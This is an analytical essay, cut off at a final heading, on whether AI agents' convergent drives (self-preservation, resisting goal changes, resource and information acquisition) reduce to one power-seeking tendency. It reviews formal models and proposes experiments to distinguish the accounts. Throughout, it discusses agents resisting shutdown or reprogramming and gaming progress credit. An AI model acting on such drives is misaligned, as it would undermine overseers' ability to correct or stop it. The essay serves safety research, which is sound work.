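# What would show whether AI agents have one power-seeking tendency or several independent drives

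## The convergent drives and the rival explanations of them

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue many of the same things as means to those goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions for their expected results, such as a person, a company or an AI program that plans and acts on its own. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve something else. People who study AI care about the idea because it might let them predict the behaviour of machines whose final goals nobody knows, and because some of the predicted behaviour, such as resisting a shutdown, would be dangerous.

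In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013) imagines a chess robot whose only final goal is to win as many games as it can against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to keep people away from the plug. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help its search, and money, which would pay for chess tutors. If a programmer tried to make it care about checkers as well, it would have a reason to resist, because it would play less chess after the change. Survival and money are not part of the robot's goal, and most of the same reasoning would apply if the goal were collecting stamps instead.

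A convergent drive is a tendency that one would expect in agents with many different final goals. The term applies regardless of where the tendency comes from, which is disputed.

### The lists, and how "power" came to cover them

The earliest well-known list is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to model and improve themselves, spell out their goals as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and act rationally on it. They would also tend to protect that function from modification and their measures of success from corruption, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. The 2013 version sorts much the same material into four clusters: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement. In *The Superintelligent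 Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses five headings: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals from changing), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

The lists differ in how they group the drives as well as in length. Omohundro treats guarding the goal as part of self-protection, because he considers the utility function the most precious part of the system. Bostrom separates the two and even puts goal preservation ahead of survival, because software that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy. Omohundro places information under resources, alongside spying and better sensors, while Bostrom places it under cognitive enhancement. Both lists classify arguments and are not based on measurements of agents, so the number of entries is not evidence of how many tendencies an agent has.

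Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither writer relied much on the word "power". Later writers grouped the drives under it. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts each of Bostrom's categories as something that promotes an agent's power to achieve its objectives, and suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power mathematically as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so money brings power and physical restraint takes it away. By this definition, an agent that lives and keeps some options open seeks more power than one that dies and keeps none, which puts survival and flexibility on a single scale.

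The boldest statement is in a footnote, where Tarsney writes that one could argue that "all plausible convergent instrumental goals are different forms of or ...". He adds that he will not argue for this and that nothing in the paper depends on it. The phrase "forms of or contributors to" combines two different claims. If money is a form of power, an agent that seeks money is already seeking power. But if survival only contributes to power, one agent might seek survival to gain power and use that power to achieve its goal, while another might seek survival simply because it helps achieve its goal.

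We also risk settling the question by definition. Carlsmith remarks that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) quotes Carlsmith's loose definition of power as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, and gives Bostrom's categories as examples. Under such a definition, anything on a list of convergent goals automatically counts as power, so calling the drives power-seeking adds nothing to calling them convergent.

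Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three notions of power in *Robustness and Resource Control*. A president has power because he controls resources that matter to other people. A traveller with money for a taxi has power because she can still reach the airport if her bus breaks down. A person can also be called powerful, even by someone who doesn't know what that person wants, if they are well placed to pursue a wide variety of goals. Having one kind of power does not guarantee having the others. The presidency, for example, brings enormous control over resources but would get in the way of a career in professional baseball.

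The claim that all the drives are one needs something like the last notion, power as the general ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. But Levinstein and Rushing tie that notion to an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants, and the agent itself usually knows. A chess robot has no obvious reason to care about abilities that serve only goals it does not have. A defender can reply that the robot cannot foresee which abilities chess will require, so it makes sense to acquire general ability. That seems right for distant goals in an unpredictable world, but much less so for a short task with known steps.

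### Four accounts of the same behaviour

Suppose the chess robot guards its plug, collects money, studies its opponents and resists reprogramming. At least four explanations are available.

According to the unified account, the convergent drives are all one tendency to gain and keep power as a means to the agent's goals. The robot somehow tracks how much it could bring about from its present position, and it guards the plug and collects money because both keep that amount high.

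The subgoal-list account doesn't need any such quantity. It holds that the robot adopted each instrumental goal separately because each helps it play chess. The robot guards its plug because it can't play while unplugged, and it wants money to pay for tutors. Bostrom's treatment fits this account fairly well, since he gives each goal its own argument and exceptions. He notes that an agent might change its final goals so that others can trust its promises, or to free the storage used by a part of them that it will hardly ever use. He also notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of greater intelligence. None of these exceptions has much to do with whether an agent should want to stay switched on. Tarsney also reports the view of another philosopher, Gallow, who accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think that power-seeking is one of them.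 If Gallow is right, there may be no single category that covers the goals on the list.

On the independent-drives account, the robot has several dispositions, each with its own strength and trigger, and they act whether or not they serve the goal. Such a robot would guard its plug even when switching off for an hour would win it more games. A habit reinforced by training would be enough to produce this behavior, even if the robot didn't "want" survival in any rich sense.

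The shared-cause account explains why the drives might rise and fall together from one agent to the next. It attributes this to something other than power, such as the quality of safety training or a learned character. If one laboratory trains its robot carefully and another does not, the second robot may well resist shutdown, accumulate money and resist reprogramming more than the first, even if these tendencies are not linked inside either robot. Carlsmith supposes that training will select strongly against observable power-seeking, which would weaken several drives at once. A learned character could strengthen several at once. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* warns that language models might express desires for power merely because their training data contains similar text, and a model that had learned to imitate a fictional rogue computer would presumably have learned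 all of that character's drives together.

### Means or end, one or many

Whether the drives are means to other goals or ends in themselves is a separate question from whether there is one drive or several, though arguments about these accounts often conflate the two. Either answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second.

| | Pursued as a means to the goal | Active whether or not it serves the goal |
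|---|---|---|
| **One tendency** | Unified account | Power wanted for its own sake |
| **Several tendencies** | Subgoal-list account | Independent-drives account |

The shared-cause account has no cell of its own because it is compatible with several. Two robots could each have a plain list of subgoals, or a set of unconnected habits, and still differ in every drive because their makers trained them differently.

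The two questions are easy to confuse. If an experimenter shows that an agent stops protecting itself as soon as survival no longer helps its goal, that is good evidence that its self-preservation was a means, and it counts against the right-hand column. It doesn't help us choose between the unified account and the subgoal list, because Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists are themselves lists of means. Omohundro calls the drives "instrumental subgoals". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, derives them one after another from what a system is trying to accomplish, and the chess robot in that talk protects itself only because it can't play chess if somebody switches it off or destroys it. Because the drives are means, Bostrom dislikes the word "drive", which suggests a psychological tug that willpower may sometimes resist. He points out that people file their tax returns, a fairly convergent goal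 in modern societies, without having any drive to do so.

LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an article Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the reference site Arbital, argues that convergence needs no extra, independent drive. Airplane passengers all buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will gather resources without a separate desire for them. Such a desire could even interfere with its goal, since the machine might keep its metal instead of making paperclips out of it.

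The same LessWrong article allows for an exception in human beings. Natural selection acted for a long time on creatures that learned by reinforcement and did not plan, and planning came only later. A pure maximiser of reproductive success would calculate how much each piece of information served that goal. People instead have curiosity, a separate drive that leads them to seek even facts that do not help them reproduce. Selection favoured gathering information as a means, but individuals want information for its own sake, and they did not reason their way to wanting it. The article grants, in a parenthesis, that some ways of developing AI might produce similar agents. That possibility deserves more weight, because developers also shape many AI systems by reinforcing behaviour, which may include gathering information or finishing the task despite interruptions.

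One drive can also have both sources. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI would want to survive even with no innate instinct for it, and that it might want to become larger or smarter as an end while also having every instrumental reason to do so. Bostrom observes that people often seem to value survival for itself as well as for its usefulness, but that artificial agents need not value it for itself. Human intuition is therefore a poor guide to why a machine would preserve itself. The strength of a drive in ordinary circumstances may come from both sources, and only unusual circumstances would show them separately.

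The remaining cell of the table, at the top right, is an agent that wants power for its own sake. In a footnote, Carlsmith describes how an agent could come to value power intrinsically because having it went along with good performance during training, but then sets this case aside to focus on power's usefulness. Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, calls stories of this kind "much less central". That may be fair for the argument about catastrophe, but setting them aside doesn't help us work out how many drives an agent has, because an agent of this kind would have a single tendency and still fail any test of whether its drives are means to something else. We can tell the two kinds of agent apart by what they do with power. A robot that wants money as a means to playing better chess spends it on tutors, while one that wants power for its own sake has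 a reason to keep the money in the bank, which makes its chess worse.

### What makes a prediction useful

Much of the behaviour that alarms people cannot separate these accounts. When an AI agent resists a shutdown, the observation fits a single tendency toward power, a subgoal, a habit and a learned character about equally well. The arithmetic of evidence makes the point exact. To compare accounts A and B in the light of an observation E, one multiplies the odds one gave them beforehand by the ratio

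P(E | A) / P(E | B),

that is, by how probable E is if A is true, divided by how probable it is if B is true. If shutdown resistance has a probability of 0.9 under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were, however often the agent resists. If some other observation had a probability of 0.8 under the unified account and 0.2 under the subgoal list, the ratio would be 4, and somebody who began at even odds would end at four to one, or 80 per cent.

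The absence of a drive can be just as uninformative. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals. But Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent that leaves resources alone may have similar scruples, so its restraint is weak evidence about whether the drives it does have are one or several.

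A useful prediction must hold if one account is true and fail if a rival is. The LessWrong article gives the example of a chess program that protects its pawns in game after game, leading a spectator to credit it with a drive to protect pawns. Ordinary positions don't test this belief, because guarding pawns and pursuing checkmate usually require the same move. The spectator needs a position in which the best route to checkmate gives up a pawn. A program with a strong enough independent drive to protect pawns will keep it, while one that guards pawns as a means to checkmate will let it go. This test addresses only whether guarding pawns is a means or an end. The spectator would need a different position to find out whether the program guards its pawns and controls the centre because of one overall estimate of its position or two separate calculations.

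## How one measure of power would produce the separate drives, and where it does not

A chess program might guard its pawns and control the centre because both improve one overall estimate of its position. The unified account of power-seeking must similarly specify a quantity that staying alive, learning things and getting money all increase, and that an observer could work out without first knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney proposes such a quantity and derives three of the drives on the usual lists from it. But each derivation relies on its own simplification, and the model doesn't produce goal preservation.

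### Power as the range of results an agent can reach

Tarsney models an agent moving through a decision tree. At some forks the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every fork where it chooses, so each strategy gives a lottery, which is a list of the probabilities of each outcome.

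Suppose the chess robot cares only about whether it wins, draws or loses. A cautious plan might give it a win with probability 0.5, a draw with 0.4 and a loss with 0.1, and a reckless plan 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. It can also choose between the two plans at random, with any odds, and so reach any mixture of them. The set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can reach from its current state describes everything it can bring about, and the set does not depend on what the agent wants.

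The agent's goal is represented separately, by a utility function with values between 0 and 1. The agent picks the reachable lottery with the highest expected utility. To represent an observer who knows nothing about the goal, Tarsney draws the utility function at random. He assumes only that the draw favours no outcome over another, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

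On the simplest definition, set inclusion, one position gives more power than another if the agent can reach every lottery there that it could reach from the other position, plus others. Proposition 1 is that a random agent choosing between two such positions is more likely to take the more powerful one. No goal makes the weaker position better, because whatever the agent would do there it can also do in the stronger one. The proof must also show that some goals make the stronger position strictly better. The stronger position offers at least one lottery that the weaker one does not. Because agents can mix strategies by tossing coins, the set of lotteries available from the weaker position has no dents or holes, so a flat surface will fit between that set and the extra lottery. The tilt of that surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the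 weaker set. Slightly different utility functions give the same ranking, and the random draw has a positive probability of picking one of them. If a tenth of random goals strictly favoured the stronger position and the rest were ties settled by a coin toss, the agent would take it with probability 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55.

A stricter definition requires the smaller set to lie in the interior of the larger one. A random agent then chooses the more powerful position with probability 1 (Proposition 2). The larger set has room on every side of the agent's favourite lottery in the weaker position, so in the stronger position the agent can reach a lottery that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that prefers some outcome to another gains from this shift. Such an agent will also accept some risk to gain power. If the weaker position is worth 0.50 to it and the stronger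 one 0.55, it will accept up to about a 9 per cent chance of an outcome worth nothing to get the stronger position.

### Three drives from one relation

The first drive is survival. A dead agent has no choices left, so it has exactly one lottery available. Tarsney supposes that a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. If so, a living agent has the dead agent's only option and usually others too. This simplifies by assuming that an idle agent affects the world exactly as an absent one does. That is roughly right for a chess robot but less so for a head of state, because her death sets off a succession and her idleness does not.

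The case for information uses a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1966 that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the robot's next opponent is equally likely to play either of two openings, and the robot has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it prepares for the right one and a 40 per cent chance if it prepares for the wrong one. Without information it wins 60 per cent of the time, and if it can find out the opening for free, it wins 80 per cent. It could also ignore what it learns and still win 60 per cent. Since ignoring the information is always possible, learning it can't shrink the set of reachable lotteries. The proof assumes that the information is free and that nobody responds to the agent having it.

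Resources fit the single measure of power least well. If money, energy or computing power make an agent better at whatever it sets out to do, they expand its set of lotteries in every direction, and Proposition 2 applies. But they do little for an agent that wants to own nothing, and Tarsney grants that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to suppose that they help with every end.

Deriving each drive requires the shared relation and a separate factual assumption, and one assumption can fail while the others hold. For example, information may be hard to get in a world where survival is easy. Someone who prefers the subgoal list could fairly say that the factual assumptions are the list, and that the shared relation adds only a common vocabulary.

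Goal preservation is missing because Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will never change. Whether it can be added depends on what counts as the agent. If the chess robot is reprogrammed to play checkers, the machine has the same money, limbs and reachable lotteries as before, so it has lost no power. But if the agent is the robot that wanted chess, the only lottery left to it is the one its successor will choose, so it has lost nearly all its power. The unified account needs the agent to be identified in the second way, and the definition of power doesn't specify that.

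### A number instead of a ranking

Turner and colleagues put a number on each position. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. For a given reward function R, let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the best possible behaviour earns starting from state s. The power of s is an average of this over many reward functions:

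POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence, and the fraction in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1.

The results are easy to see in a small case where each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states can choose the one with the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

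Unlike Tarsney's relation, this measure ranks every pair of positions, but it requires assuming a distribution of goals. If the only possible reward were for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about "most" goals by taking any reward function, swapping the rewards among states, and counting how many of the shuffled versions fit the result. By this count, agents that maximise average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown, because it is only one of many states they could settle in. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that such agents would also accumulate resources.

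The same scale can also measure the power an agent gains by learning, if we drop the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues imagine an agent facing five possible final states, with rewards distributed as above. Its power is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. This puts survival and knowledge on one scale, as the unified account requires.

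Power can be measured in more than one way, however. *Empowerment*, a measure from information theory, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe a set number of steps later. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so eight reachable states give 3 bits. It does not depend on a reward function. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary, and they construct a state whose empowerment keeps changing as that number alternates between odd and even. They also describe two environments that have equal empowerment, even though the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later one independently in only one of them. A defender of the unified account has to specify which measure the agent is supposed to track.

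### Where the drives come apart

Randomly chosen goals don't favour all the drives equally. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if we sampled her desires at random. The sampling favours no possible world over any other, and her desire for one world is independent of her desire for the rest. In a one-off choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the rational one, whatever the acts are. With three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen.

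Biases appear when Sia has more options or will face later choices. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow notes that this may even bias her against making herself cleverer, since she can't foresee what she would do afterwards. She is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly get the first prize. Keeping them is better if she currently prefers at least one of the two worlds where she keeps them to the world where she changes them. If the values she assigns to the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two-thirds of the time.

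The remaining bias is towards choices that leave more choices for later. Gallow gives an example in which this bias, which resembles a drive for both power and survival, works against survival. An agent called Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and face the same choice again if she lives. If the game allows ten rounds, she has eleven complete plans, depending on when she stops, if ever, and ten of them begin by pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan and stick to it, she would usually start a game in which she has only a 16 per cent chance of surviving all ten rounds. Tarsney's relation does not rank the two options, because only the safe option guarantees survival, while the gamble offers plans that the safe option rules out.

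Much of the disagreement about survival comes from what the agent is allowed to care about. Gallow lets Sia have desires about how she gets somewhere as well as where she ends up. Different acts then always lead to different worlds, so the lotteries reachable down two branches never overlap and neither set can include the other. Tarsney and Turner et al. attach value to outcomes or states that an agent can often reach by several routes. Their models better fit a robot that cares only about winning at chess, while Gallow's better fits an agent that would rather not take time off from calculating digits of pi.

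A critic objected online that the models contain no acts resembling the ones on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove results about every model, and that the later results cover sequences of choices. I think the critic has a point about the emphasis, though not about the proofs, because a theorem about all decisions can be true even if most decisions involving an off-switch favor the same kind of act.

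Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, answers Gallow differently. If a goal takes time to achieve, a shutdown before then lowers the chance of achieving it. This follows from the goal itself, without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of this effect but not its size, so it shows an incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't predict what the agent will do. The reply is good, but it explains why an agent would seek survival without using a general measure of power, so it supports the list of separate subgoals at least as much as the unified account.

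| | Tarsney | Turner and colleagues | Gallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survival** | Follows if idleness and absence have the same effects | Follows for most goals, for long-run average reward | No general bias |
| **Information or better thinking** | Follows if free | Raises the power of an agent that is still learning | No general bias |
| **Resources** | Follows if useful for every end | Conjectured | No general bias |
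| **Keeping the goal** | Outside the model | Outside the model | Biased towards it in many decisions |

The last row poses a difficulty for the idea of a single tendency, because goal preservation is the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's analysis supports most, and it is the one that both measures of power leave out.

It also faces an objection of its own. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to preserve those goals. On their account, the chess robot never acts irrationally by abandoning chess, because once it has done so, chess is no longer a goal it is failing to pursue.

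The natural reply is that agreeing to the change is itself an act, and the robot performs it while its goal is still to play chess. A machine that chooses acts by their expected effect on chess will refuse. I think this is enough to predict what such a machine will do, whatever rationality strictly requires. But goal preservation then depends on how the agent makes its choices, and Southan, Ward and Semler are right that we can't infer it just from the fact that the agent has a goal.

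### Four outcomes and two kinds of agent

Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and always tell us which one a random agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about how the agents' goals arise.

His example has four outcomes. On one branch, the agent can strike out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. On the other, it can boost any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Striking out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, so it strikes out. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Striking out a bad outcome gives it 1/3 and boosting the good one gives 1/2, so it boosts. A random draw can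 produce almost exclusively one kind of agent or the other without favouring any particular outcome. So whichever branch we call more powerful, some population of agents will nearly always choose the other.

If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, an agent between these extremes prefers striking out exactly when the two middle outcomes are worth more than 1 in total. The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the worst outcome and the hard-to-please agent wants a chance at the best one, which are different kinds of power.

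Averaging does not distinguish the two branches here. Tarsney mentions a tempting measure that finds the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities. Both branches score 31/48 on this measure. They also tie, at 0.6, if we average the best achievable utility over independent, uniformly distributed goals, in the manner of Turner and colleagues.

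The rankings become more useful near the top of the scale. The ability to bring about any outcome with certainty includes every other set of lotteries, and Tarsney expects an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly that much power to find it tempting, unless its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require very large sacrifices. In a world of many competing agents, where gaining some options means losing others, the rankings often don't determine which choice gives more power. Present AI agents work in such a world, which makes the unified account harder to test.

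### Thorstad's criticism of the theorems

Thorstad doubts that facts about most possible goals bear on any actual agent. An agent whose values favour its own shutdown will act on those values, even if most ways of shuffling them would make it avoid shutdown. The existence of those alternatives also doesn't show that the agent nearly had different values. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her does not have that preference by luck, even though swapping the two values would make them a robber. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that developers choose how to train their systems, so theorems that assume nothing about the developers don't describe what the developers will produce.

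In a second argument, Thorstad challenges the use of state counts to predict what agents will do. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Either we accept that, and have an easy way to make agents safe, or we say that a sensible agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same. But if we say that, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

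Both arguments undermine results that depend on relabelling outcomes. These include the theorems of Turner and colleagues and two looser definitions of power in Tarsney's paper, which count a position as stronger if its set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of the weaker position's set. The best reply is that inclusion and interiority don't involve relabelling. Dreamland doesn't include the lotteries available outside it, so neither definition ranks it above them. Proposition 2 also holds for every agent that maximises expected utility over outcomes and isn't wholly indifferent, whichever goals training produces. Tarsney allows that an agent with a separate aversion to gaining power could still decline it. This reply defends the mathematics, but Tarsney also says that real choices rarely if ever satisfy either definition, which limits where the results apply.

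### When the two accounts predict the same choices

If we replace goal-free measures of power with the agent's chance of achieving its own goal, the misfits disappear. The easy-to-please agent strikes out and the hard-to-please agent boosts, each because that gives it more power.

The unified account now makes the same predictions as the subgoal list. Suppose the chess robot can have either a faster processor, which would raise its chance of winning from 60 to 70 per cent, or a tutor, which would raise it to 66. Both accounts predict that it will take the processor, the unified account because the processor gives it more power and the subgoal-list account because that subgoal does more for chess. If the tutor would instead raise the chance to 75 per cent, both predict that it will take the tutor. In general, let V(a) be the best result the agent can expect, by its own goal, after taking action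 a. Under both accounts the agent chooses the action with the highest V, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for every choice.

Gallow compares this sort of power to free birthday candles, which can't hurt to have but which nobody predicts superintelligent machines will stockpile.

The unified account adds something only if a measure of power calculated without knowing an agent's goal predicts the choices of agents with different goals. To test this, an experimenter would choose the measure M in advance and calculate it from the environment and the agent's abilities. She would then give agents many different goals and offer them pairs of positions with different values of M. The difference in M should come from survival in some pairs and from money or information in others. A weak version of the unified account predicts that agents will usually take the position with the higher M, even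 when their goals played no part in choosing the measure. It also predicts that this one score will predict choices as well as a set of scores, one for each drive, with separately fitted weights.

Passing this would show that M is a useful summary. It would not yet rule out the subgoal list, because positions with more options tend to be better for most goals anyway. The stricter version has to hold the agent's own goal constant:

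log-odds of choosing a over b = u × [V(a) − V(b)] + w × [M(a) − M(b)],

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing a divided by the probability of choosing b. The weight u measures how strongly the agent follows its own goal, and w how strongly it follows general power beyond what the goal requires. On the subgoal list w should be zero. On the unified account it should be positive, and about the same whatever the goal and wherever the extra power comes from. If w were large for survival and zero for money, that would look more like independent drives.

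An ideal planner would have w = 0 on either account, because a correct V already includes the value of keeping options open. The unified account must therefore be about limited agents, which can't calculate everything and use general power as a rough guide. Their w should be positive when it is hard to foresee what the goal will require, and shrink towards zero when it is obvious. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would keep a positive w even when the goal's requirements were obvious.

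Turner and colleagues have in effect designed a suitable environment, although they built it to show that seeking power isn't optimal by definition. The agent can move to a position with a power of 3/4, from which it can reach three resting places, or to one with a power of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. With random rewards, the move to the more powerful position is optimal only a third of the time, when the extra resting place is the best one. Otherwise it is a detour. If thirty agents are split evenly so that each resting place is the goal of ten, then ten will move to the more powerful position if they follow their goals, and all thirty will if they simply follow power. Only the twenty agents for which that move is a detour can distinguish the two cases.

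A test can also offer the agent two positions that serve its goal equally well and differ only in M. If the probability of choosing the more powerful position were 0.8 under the unified account and 0.5 under the subgoal list, eight such choices out of ten would favour the unified account by a factor of about 7.

Some experiments with reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards, address parts of this. Turner and colleagues cite Atari experiments in which avoiding death helped both with finishing the game and with satisfying a reward for curiosity. Here one drive serves two goals, as we would expect on every account except perhaps independent drives. They also cite Schaul and others (2015), whose program learned regularities in the value of states across many goals, which suggests that some states are good for a wide range of goals. That supports the existence of something like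 M but doesn't show that it guides agents.

In studies of empowerment in games, which Turner and colleagues also describe, designers made the measure the characters' objective. Characters that minimised the human player's empowerment became adversaries, and those that maximised it became helpful. The measure evidently captures something real about control, but because the characters were given it as an objective, the studies don't show whether agents with other goals also behave as though they tracked it. Clark describes POWERplay, a set of software tools that Harris released in 2022 for measuring power-seeking incentives in reinforcement learning, including in settings with several agents. It could supply the M for the test, but the experimenter would still have to compare M with the choices of trained agents whose goals differ.

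Language-model agents would be harder to test this way. Nobody can list all the states of an office network or an email account, so an experimenter can't average over them. The experimenter would instead need small artificial worlds with a few outcomes, and a description that makes clear which outcomes remain possible after each choice.

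## Whether one drive takes the place of another

If an agent wants several things only because they help it reach a goal, losing one of them should change how much it wants the others. A chess robot that can't stop people from unplugging it might try harder to copy itself onto another machine, since a copy would serve its goal nearly as well. It might also give up saving money for a tutor, since it couldn't pay one once unplugged. Because losing one thing can strengthen or weaken the desire for another, anyone testing whether drives replace each other has to work out beforehand which reaction to expect in that setting.

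### Substitutes and complements

Two goods are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, a study of whether worms choose food as economic theory predicts, gives black and blue pens as an example of substitutes, and left and right shoes as an example of complements.

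The definition also applies to an agent that values a means only by how much it raises the agent's chance of success. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) treats information this way, valuing a signal only by how much it improves a decision. The value of a second signal is the value of having both minus the value of having the first alone. If that difference shrinks as the first signal improves, the two are substitutes. Survival, money and computing power can be treated the same way.

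Take a task that either of two machines can do. The original works with probability a, a backup works with probability b, and their failures are independent. The task fails only if both machines fail, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Suppose the original can raise its own reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 by guarding its plug. With no backup (b = 0), this adds 0.40 to the chance of success. With a backup that works nine times in ten (b = 0.9), guarding the plug raises that chance only from 0.95 to 0.99, a gain of 0.04. The danger to the plug is the same in both cases, but guarding it is worth a tenth as much when there is a backup. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues that staying in operation isn't necessarily useful, because another system may take over.

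Suppose that to succeed, the robot itself has to be running and also needs enough computing power. If it survives with probability s and its resources suffice with probability q, its chance of success is s × q. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.30 to that chance if the robot is sure to survive (s = 1), but only 0.03 if s = 0.1. Extra computing power is worth less to a robot that is unlikely to survive, so here the two drives should strengthen and weaken together. Thorstad complains that Turner and colleagues suggest "without extended argument" that avoiding shutdown will lead to accumulating resources. The product s × q provides an argument, but only for resources that are useless once the robot is gone.

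Both formulas describe what an agent has, but experiments usually measure what it tries to get, which can mislead. *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish* applies biologists' asset protection principle to feeding. An animal with good energy reserves should feed only where it is safe, while a hungry one should accept more danger from predators to recover. Reserves and safety are complements, since reserves are useless to a fish that gets eaten. Yet the well-fed fish protects itself more and forages less, so counting the two activities alone would show a trade-off. The experimenter therefore has to fix the agent's supply of one means and then measure how hard it tries to get the other.

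The same two means can switch from substitutes to complements when only the agent's beliefs change. In *All Substitution Is Local*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) describe an agent with three possible actions that is unsure which of three states the world is in. One information source helps it recognise the first state, and another the second. If the agent is undecided between those two states, either source alone is worth 2.5 units of reward, but after it consults one, the other adds only about 0.09. If it thinks the third state is likely, the first source alone is worth nothing, but consulting it raises the value of the second from about 0.068 to 0.085.

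Two sources of information can be substitutes only if some result from the first would change what the agent decides. This is a proven theorem, but nobody has extended it to survival or money. It still suggests that an experimenter hoping to see one such means substitute for another should pick a situation where having the first would change the agent's plan.

### What the accounts predict

The unified account and the subgoal-list account are hard to tell apart here because both predict that drives will substitute for each other in some settings and rise and fall together in others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Bostrom's test for a subgoal as whether attaining it raises the agent's chances of realising its goal. How much survival raises those chances depends on whether there is a backup. An agent that keeps its list of subgoals up to date will therefore remove survival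 when a good backup becomes available, without using any measure of general power.

An agent might also draw up its list once and never revise it. It would then keep guarding its plug after the backup arrived, just as an agent with an independent drive would. Training could produce something similar. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that mistakes progress towards its goal for reaching it. In one case, the goal is for the agent to shut itself down. It gets some credit for steps towards shutdown, so it has an incentive to stay on and keep collecting credit.

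*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a mild example of an agent responding to a means it no longer needs. A language-model agent moved through a grid in which a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and it reliably fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's behaviour. The agent seems to have sought the key partly as a means to the goal and partly from a cruder tendency.

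A substitution test mainly separates drives that serve the agent's goal from drives that operate regardless of it, and even then a failure to substitute has to be interpreted carefully. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that an agent may have several final goals, and that what helps with one need not help with the whole set. For example, a robot may keep guarding its plug even when a backup can play chess in its place, because the backup won't pursue the robot's other goals. Continued guarding is therefore evidence of an independent drive only if the backup covers all of the agent's goals.

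### When drives share a budget

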